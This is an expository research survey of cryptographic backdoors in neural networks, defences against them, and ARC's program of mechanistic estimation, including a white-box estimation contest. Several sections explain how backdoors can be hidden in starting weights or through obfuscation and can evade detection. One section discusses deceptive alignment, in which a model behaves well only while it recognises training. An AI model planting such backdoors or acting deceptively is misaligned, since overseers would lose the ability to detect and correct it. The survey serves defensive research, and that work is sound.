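Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, people without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those found with the secret. Their own theorem avoids this problem and applies to networks with many layers. It requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers not to magnify or shrink differences too much. The secret then gives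 pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output.

Even a test with unlimited computing time could barely determine whether such a network has a backdoor, because honestly trained networks contain pairs like these too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such a pair efficiently without the secret. An honestly trained network can therefore have surprising behaviour that nobody planted or can efficiently find.

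### A game between attacker and defender

It may be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find a backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of yes-or-no functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger x*.
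3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original, so the defender could only guess.

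Without limits on computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. For example, the functions "Is x at least t?" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t gives a yes for the smaller of two numbers and a no for the larger.

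To win, the defender learns a new function from samples of the suspect function's outputs and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's output. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. Each prediction then uses about 200,000 samples, which have at most a 20% chance of including any input on which f and f* differ. With enough predictions, the defender wins at least about 99.85% of the time.

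The general defence strategy takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time one exists for any class of functions that is efficiently PAC learnable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples, whatever distribution the examples come from.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the converse fails in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function. Their example is a class of random functions that is defendable but not efficiently learnable. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give a similar example without the shared random function. AISI lists finding a natural class that is defendable but not learnable as a central open problem.

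A defence for decision trees can use the function's structure instead of learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. If every input is equally likely, a fraction 1/2ⁿ of inputs follows any given path of n questions. Suppose the trigger's path has j questions in f and k in f*. All inputs that follow both paths get different answers from the two trees, and they make up at least 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ of the total. If ε is below 1/2⁶⁰, one of the paths must have more than 30 questions. In an original tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following such a long path. The long path is therefore almost certainly in f*, and the defender can reject any input whose path has more than 30 questions.

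A similar check on the gates of a circuit can fail. Thomas Read found two formulas that differ only on a single input, the backdoor's trigger. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least 1/8 of the time, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual pattern at any gate. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that outputs 1 extremely rarely, so a defender might have to find the right way to rewrite a computation before checking it.

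### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit as another that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can determine which one an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

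ARC describes obfuscation as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour. Boaz Barak and others proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker property, but it is still a problem for methods that explain a network's output by how the network calculates it. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) always agrees with x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). If someone pads these two circuits to the same size and obfuscates one of them, no efficient test can determine which one it was.

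Assuming one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. In their proof, f and f* differ only on the trigger. A polynomial-time defender does hardly better than guessing, even with the full description of the function and the input in question. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key can be replaced by one that computes every output except one. The missing output looks random to anyone who has only the replacement key.

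If these assumptions hold, no efficient method given only a network's finished weights can recognise every possible trigger, because neural networks can compute essentially anything that Boolean circuits can. This is a worst-case result. Bogdanov and colleagues consider backdoors based on obfuscation far from practical, and note that in an earlier construction for language models, even the models without backdoors had to contain obfuscated circuits.

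### Defending without detecting

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by using regularities in the correct answers.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If the defender repeats this with new values of u, the majority answer is nearly always the correct sum, even though the defender never learns which inputs cause errors.

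They prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only queries the model, so obfuscating its weights would not help the attacker. However, the defender must know what kind of function the correct answers follow. They also prove that no such defence works for every distribution. Nobody has found a comparably simple form for the correct answers to the questions people ask language models.

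Extra computation after an input arrives can also help. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study inputs designed to cause errors. They prove that every efficiently learnable classification task has an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion gates, √S is a million.

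They also construct a task with many valid answers per input, for which a defence that computes after seeing the input is strictly stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The defence needs only about √S extra computation, where S is the size of the training computation, apart from a factor that depends on input length. Fuller computation is therefore provably safer than a quick answer for this task, though the task is artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions.

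### Watching training

ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, because it does not expect to extract every learned fact from the finished weights. Whenever the model learned a fact, that fact would also be added to the estimator's advice π, even if no person knew it. A harmful plan that relied on the fact would then raise the estimated risk of catastrophe.

The obfuscated circuits give this plan some support. A defender with the original key could compute f's output on the given input and compare it with the suspect function's output. The attacker needs that key to construct f*, so a full record of the attacker's work would include it.

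Such a record has to begin early enough. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) distinguishes the ways a secret can enter a model. For each one, the table shows what someone watching training would see.

| Where the secret enters | Can cryptography hide it in the finished model? | What a record of training would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | No, if the defender has enough labelled examples | The examples and their labels |
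| Training inputs chosen with the secret | Not ruled out, but no known attack achieves it | The inputs, but not how someone chose them |
| Random starting weights | Yes, for some networks | Normal-looking data and updates |
| Direct changes to the weights | Yes, under cryptographic assumptions | The changes, if the record covers them |

Training on labelled examples cannot teach a model to recognise triggers if no efficient algorithm can learn to recognise them, because the training would itself be such an algorithm. If training does succeed, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same algorithm and learn to recognise the triggers too.

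Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models followed the rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders given the same number of examples recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and the models and the defenders both scored within two percentage points of chance. The models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Because the lists were so short, the failure is evidence of the limits of ordinary training methods rather than of unbreakable encryption.

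The defenders in these tests knew which examples were triggers. Someone with a complete copy of the training data would have the same examples but might not know which ones to suspect. In another experiment, Kaneko found candidate triggers by searching the backdoored model. This worked well when a trigger had to contain up to eight particular phrases, but when it had to contain ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

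A backdoor planted in the starting weights is a harder test of ARC's plan. In the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, backdoored training uses the same data and update rule as honest training, and differs only in how the random numbers for the first layer are generated. A record of what changes during training would therefore not contain the secret, and the starting weights look normal.

The watcher would also have to know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that the customer could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several parties could generate them together. They warn that such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself, and that these remedies are much less useful when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. A company that trains its own model can generate its own random numbers.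 But if it starts from someone else's finished model, watching only the later training could miss whatever the earlier training introduced.

Even a complete record may be hard to turn into useful advice. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the search for explanations as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. In a more recent account of the plan, ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and communicating it to an estimator.

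### What ordinary training might hide

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it recognises that it is in training, and behaves badly when it no longer sees signs of training. In deceptive alignment, no attacker holds a key. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Kaneko's weighted-sum experiment also suggests this, since training failed to find such a rule even from examples made to teach it. But ARC thinks a less formal kind of obfuscation is plausible, because people still cannot follow most of what trained networks do.

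The defences may not work outside the game either. Learning a new function from samples works in the game because the trigger is random, so the new function probably doesn't share the backdoor. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning, and training another model in a similar way could produce the same reasoning. If most of the new models were deceptive, a majority vote would approve the harmful answer.

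A defence based on structure, such as Xu's proposed alarm for a changed date check, might do better because it does not require training another model. ARC has proposed changing the game to study such cases, for example by limiting the attacker's computing power or giving the defender a full record of the attacker's computation.

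## Can reasoning from a network's weights match running it on samples?

ARC's plan to watch training depends on an estimator that can turn recorded structure into accurate numbers. For years ARC had no standard for how accurate those numbers should be. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the standard that, for the same amount of computation, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs.

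This standard is demanding because sampling works without any understanding of the network. Random inputs are very likely to be representative whatever the network computes. But sampling gives almost no information about events too rare to appear in the sample. ARC expects that a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

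### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. If ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well. In ARC's first attempt at stating it, every network architecture M has an estimator G. For every setting of the network's weights, there is also some advice π, not much longer than the list of weights, with which G meets three conditions for every ε:

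1. It takes time at most proportional to (1/ε²) × Time(M), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

Sampling itself meets the first two conditions on average, so the difficulty lies entirely in the third.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context. For a language model, c might be a company's instructions to the model and x a random message from a user. The estimator receives c and has to estimate the average output over x. The second condition becomes

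E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where θ is the list of weights and E_c is an average over random contexts. The advice cannot depend on c. A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so π cannot list all the answers and has to describe the network in a more general way.

The condition allows inaccuracy for some contexts because a network could treat c as a program and run it on x, and no advice written in advance could explain every possible program.

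An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. An explaining algorithm receives the same random choices as the training algorithm and builds π while training builds the weights. It may take at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two take equally long, producing the model requires twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

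The estimator can use π without verifying it. Suppose a training algorithm tries millions of random weight settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the claim unchecked. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can check, but would then allow the estimator extra time in proportion to the size of θ, a factor of at least a billion for a network with a billion weights. The more practical version therefore relies on an accurate record of training.

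Wu and colleagues go further and make what they acknowledge is a bold conjecture, that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure when given the history of how training or selection produced the weights. If this is true, researchers could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of each network's strategy, without having them play.

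### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 random inputs, the rule forbids assuming that they are correlated in general.

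In one of ARC's examples, a mechanistic estimate and a sampling estimate differ only in what they divide by. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The problem is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Both methods calculate λ for m of these numbers and add up the results. Sampling divides the sum by m. The mechanistic method divides it by 2³⁰, because it estimates λ as 0 for every number it hasn't checked. Suppose m is 1,000, and 520 of the values are +1 and 480 are −1. The sum is 40, so sampling estimates the average as 0.04, while the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004.

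The mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling if the values of λ behave like coin flips. The sum of a billion coin flips is typically about 33,000 away from zero, so the true average would be around 0.00003 from zero. Sampling 1,000 values has a typical error of 0.03, about a thousand times as large.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ averages close to zero and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. ARC described the second as unproven, but wrote that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude then proved in November 2026. The hypothesis does not imply full independence, but it does imply that the sum of λ over the numbers up to N grows little faster than √N, which is enough for this example.

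If an assumption like this were false, the estimate could be badly wrong, and checking a few thousand more numbers would hardly improve it. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, some argument explains the failure, and that the estimator could use this argument as advice. The principle therefore depends on the same belief as the no-coincidence conjecture.

A mechanistic method may use random numbers, for instance to choose which values of λ to check. It may also rely on samples for facts about the outside world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC would measure the inputs and then reason mechanistically about what the model does with them. ARC treats the model differently from the outside world because training has adjusted the model's weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, perhaps deceptively, and nothing has adjusted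 the world in that way.

### What structure can add

ARC wants to use these estimates in adversarial training. Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for the kinds of input that make catastrophe most likely, and train the model to lower the probability on those inputs. Both the search and the training need an estimate of that probability, and sampling is far too slow if catastrophes are rare.

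Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes roughly 3 million runs, or somewhat more for a precise answer.

That saving comes entirely from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Plain sampling would find such failures after a few million runs, so it would be safer than presuming independence without looking for shared causes.

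A second example shows why ARC thinks that knowing a circuit's structure is enough to match sampling. A circuit has 100 input bits, and the gate-by-gate method estimates that it outputs 1 half of the time. The true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, π can include this fact and the estimator needs no runs. Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings might give 1 for no further reason. If π includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can still check all 1,024 settings in about a tenth of the time that sampling takes.

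An estimator with time for only 512 runs can check half of the settings and assume 1/2 for each of the rest. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling. In cases like this, ARC expects only to match sampling or do slightly better, so the general principle is limited to matching it.

The principle would cover ordinary computer programs too. ARC considers an estimator that receives a random program as its context, with no advice, and estimates the program's average output. To satisfy the principle, its estimates would have to approach the right answer for every program as it got more time, so it would probably have to search for structure itself. One possible approach is to find a method that works for programs that can't be shortened, then use a shortened version of any other program as the advice. The hope is that any structure that misleads the estimator also allows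 the program to be shortened.

### Random half-spaces and other products

The first problem ARC solved under this standard is geometric. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the fraction of directions that are within 90 degrees of all of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros.

Each half-space contains half of the directions, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ as the fraction that lies in all k half-spaces. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, this estimate is 1/4, but the true fraction is 1/3 because half-spaces that face similar ways overlap more.

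The algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies it by one function per half-space, each equal to 1 inside its half-space and 0 outside. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the low-degree polynomial that has the smallest average squared error. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. This is a case of deduction-projection, with polynomials as the simpler family.

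Even straight-line approximations capture most of the overlap in the two-vector example. If x is a Gaussian vector, the approximation for v₁ is roughly 0.5 + 0.4(v₁·x), where v₁·x is the dot product. Multiplying this by the approximation for v₂ and averaging over x gives 0.25 + 0.16 × cos 60°, or 0.33.

Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate but slower. To match sampling, ARC uses the largest degree d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions (n = 100) and enough time for 10,000 samples (1/ε² = 10,000), the degree is 2. Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials reduces this to nearly 1/ε².

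ARC has extended the method to other products of random functions, including those for the random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices of −1s and 1s. These solutions use no advice, because the random vectors or entries are the context and there are no other weights to explain. ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with arbitrary covariances, or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

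### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues compare cumulant propagation with sampling on networks with random weights. A network with n neurons in each layer needs about n² multiplications per layer for each input, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε².

A straightforward version of cumulant propagation fails because its error does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues make two corrections. The first is to separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, computing them by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself.

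The second correction applies when K, the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks, is odd. The method then tracks one extra number, a sum of next-order cumulants in which the neurons appear in identical pairs. When K is 1, the method otherwise tracks only means, and the extra number is the layer's total variance. This variance matters because the mean output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many inputs, so its variance depends mostly on the previous layer's total and very little on how that total is divided among the neurons.

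With both corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. Without them, the error levels off in both theory and experiments, and the method does worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues prove that the corrected method matches sampling, reaching a mean squared error proportional to ε² in time n²/ε². A faster version stores each large table of cumulants as a combination of smaller tables, which reduces the time to n/ε² without changing the answer. The faster result requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². For a network 256 neurons wide, sampling would need roughly 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy.

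The theorems cover polynomial activation functions and networks whose depth stays fixed while their width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error for a network with L hidden layers of width n is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, in units of the output's variance, where K is the order of the approximation. If so, added depth offsets the benefit of added width, and the bound grows faster with depth at higher orders.

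The experiments used ReLU networks, with each network's reference value computed from about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the faster versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower for most settings. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though according to the theory, greater width should restore the advantage. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spreads the sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

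These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than seconds. In the current code, steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

They also tested rare events, by changing the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that it outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The estimator tracked cumulants up to third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. When an event's probability is below 1 in 5,695, that many samples do worse than guessing zero. The estimator's relative error stayed under 30% down to probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 2 in a million. It did better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

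This is the clearest evidence so far that a mechanistic method can estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. But the only rare events here are extreme outputs of a random network, and a nearly Gaussian description suits those outputs well. A hidden trigger would be a different kind of rare event, because it depends on specific structure in the weights.

A mechanistic estimate also varies smoothly enough with the weights to be used as a training objective. Wu and colleagues trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network by minimising the estimated difference between their outputs, without running either network on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent on samples. They suggest that the estimator loses accuracy as the weights become less random during training.

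ARC has made partial progress on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Here π is useful because it contains tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn these tables during training. Calculating the average output from them requires summing an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC could do this only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

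### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, and any amount of help from language models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

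An entry's score in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, or by a set minimum share if it used less. Lower scores are better. The final ranking comes from running each team's chosen entry on new, unseen networks.

The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with 8 layers. Phase 1, which ended in the summer, kept the width but used 32 layers. The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

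*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such method. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so the effect of the input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction has to vary. The method replaces random directions with a fixed set, spaced so evenly that averaging over it gives the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5. It uses no randomness, but it is still not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because averaging the outputs assumes that untested directions behave like the ones in the set.

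Several entrants tried to avoid sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents a mechanistic entry based on cumulant propagation, in which a few fitted numbers replace the fourth-order cumulants. The team posted it alongside a separate entry designed to score well. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a layer-by-layer method with corrections fitted to earlier runs. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, which lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, Pepper (2026) trained a model to update the means and covariances from layer to layer.

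The table compares these entries with plain sampling. The scores come from the public test networks, not the final ranking.

| Phase 1 method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread directions with a layer-by-layer correction (Team Puffi's second entry) | 0.9 |
| Evenly spread directions | 1.6 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Layer-by-layer estimate with fitted corrections | 10.0 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 16.5 |
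| Learned layer-by-layer estimate | 19.5 |

Mechanistic reasoning helped even the leading entry in this group, Team Puffi's second. That entry ran the network on evenly spread directions and also estimated layer 9's activations from the weights. The difference between the two results at layer 9 indicated how unrepresentative the directions were. Using that difference to correct the final answer reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published write-ups.

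### Why the estimates drift

Entrants measured in some detail why layer-by-layer estimates go wrong in deep networks. The survey collects their results, which are the entrants' own measurements.

A small error in the estimated means passes through each layer at about its original size, so the errors that each layer adds build up over all 32 layers. One entrant found that a method tracking means and covariances had a mean squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Nearly all of that error came from the estimated means. Combining the true means with estimated variances gave an error about 50 times smaller than combining estimated means with the true variances.

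The errors of different layers also partly cancel, which makes them hard to correct one at a time. In one experiment, replacing the estimated variances with the true ones made the final estimate 8.5 times worse, because the rest of the method had been tuned to the estimated variances. In another, a model could predict most of the error that each layer added to the standard deviations, but correcting it did not improve the final estimate.

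One entrant found that some of the error was systematic, with estimates about 0.8% too high across different networks. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992 cut the mean squared error to about a third. At this depth, this correction did as well as tracking all the third-order cumulants, with one five-hundredth of the computation. Another entrant later found almost the same factor, 0.993, but nobody has derived it from the equations.

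This is an example of an error with a hidden pattern. The estimator works from the weights but errs in the same direction each time, and anyone who compares its estimates with samples from a few networks can predict the error. However, a correction factor found this way is not mechanistic, because it assumes that new networks will resemble those already measured. Deriving the factor from the structure of random ReLU networks would remove this objection.

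Better information about each layer would reduce the error but not eliminate it. When Pepper gave a layer-by-layer method the true means and covariances at every step, the method's mean squared error was 4.7 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. The remaining error came from relations among neurons that means and covariances don't capture.

Published write-ups may not represent the field. One entrant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found that almost none of those that beat their own score had a write-up. In August, a rescoring removed the two best public scores, which were lower than any published method could explain. The best remaining entry scored 0.18 in the table's units, five times better than Team Puffi's second entry, and its method was still unpublished when the survey appeared.

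### Wider networks

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in Wu and colleagues' networks with four hidden layers, where cumulant propagation clearly beat sampling. The budget was again enough for about 65,000 runs.

The change made a large difference on the public leaderboard. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a one-person entry that ranked about tenth in September. It tracks third-order cumulants and an approximation of the fourth-order ones. It scored about 0.05 × 10⁻⁷, more than 200 times better than pure sampling, which scored about 12 × 10⁻⁷. Its mean squared error was about 55 times lower, and it used only a quarter of the budget.

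Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced the computation by removing duplicate calculations and compressing the contributions of earlier layers, which become simpler as they pass through later layers. Claude wrote all the code, and 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.

A few of the entry's constants come from measurements on eight public networks. The entry uses one set of them to estimate part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, which halved the error. 504aldo did not know why this relation holds. The entry is therefore not fully mechanistic under ARC's strict rule, although it runs no samples through the network it is estimating. The leaders had slightly lower errors and used about 15% of the budget, but had not published their methods.

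Other entrants combined the two approaches. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an estimate weighted 0.75 to covariance propagation and 0.25 to sampling. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.04, so they partly cancelled, and blending improved the score by about 25%. The blend still scored far behind the entries that tracked third-order cumulants.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October. A participant's post on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December. The scores on new networks could therefore still change the ranking, and it is not known whether the winning methods in Phase 2 avoid sampling.

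The public scores already support the principle for networks that are wide compared with their depth, where the theory predicted success. Phase 1 is evidence that matching sampling in deeper networks is hard with current methods, but it is not a counterexample to the principle, which requires only that a suitable estimator exists. Wu and colleagues do not know whether one exists for random networks as the depth grows without limit, or for narrow networks, where the width stays fixed while the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

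## Do these methods explain trained models?

The networks in ARC's contest had random weights. Training adds structure to a network's weights, and ARC hopes that advice about this structure will let an estimator predict what the network does. This approach requires a way to tell whether a piece of advice explains a behaviour or merely restates it.

### Surprise accounting

One such measure, surprise accounting, comes from ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It counts surprise in bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The total surprise of a behaviour has two parts:

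total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part is roughly the explanation's length and counts the facts in it that could have turned out differently. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 input bits. Its two halves have the same layout and take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

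| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate with independent inputs outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so each of the 256 outputs now has only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, bits of surprise.

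At the inputs, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other has none, while the NOT gates further on always match. This makes the outputs of the halves slightly anticorrelated, which raises the estimated chance of a 1 from 75% to about 78%. But describing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than that. The pattern becomes useful only when the last observation is added, that one half has an AND gate wherever the other has an OR. Since NOT (x AND y) is the same as (NOT x) OR (NOT y), the two halves always compute opposite outputs, so one of them must output 1 and no surprise remains.

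ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it to get the bottom half. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, and the explanation is also 23 bits long. When the two numbers match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, ARC compares the explanation's length with how strongly training selected the weights, which cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

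The best explanation is a proof in this example, but it may not be in others. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, the best available explanation may be a list of them.

### From proofs to estimates

ARC compares its approach with work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs used the network's structure but gave looser bounds, because a proof must allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, even those that hardly matter.

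Gabriel Wu's heuristic explanation of the same transformer approximates these interactions instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, divided into four families by task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The table shows the three that ARC describes in detail.

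| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equally efficient | Nearly full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | Partial |

The task is to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The 10-parameter network's answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough. The other two contain inputs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, so a₀ and a₁ must be nearly equal too. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect this error rate.

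The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four regions, and 11 from their near-equality in each of the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection during training. The analysis also shows how to choose weights by hand so that the model never makes a mistake.

Checking every region would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon contain far more bits than the weights. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network.

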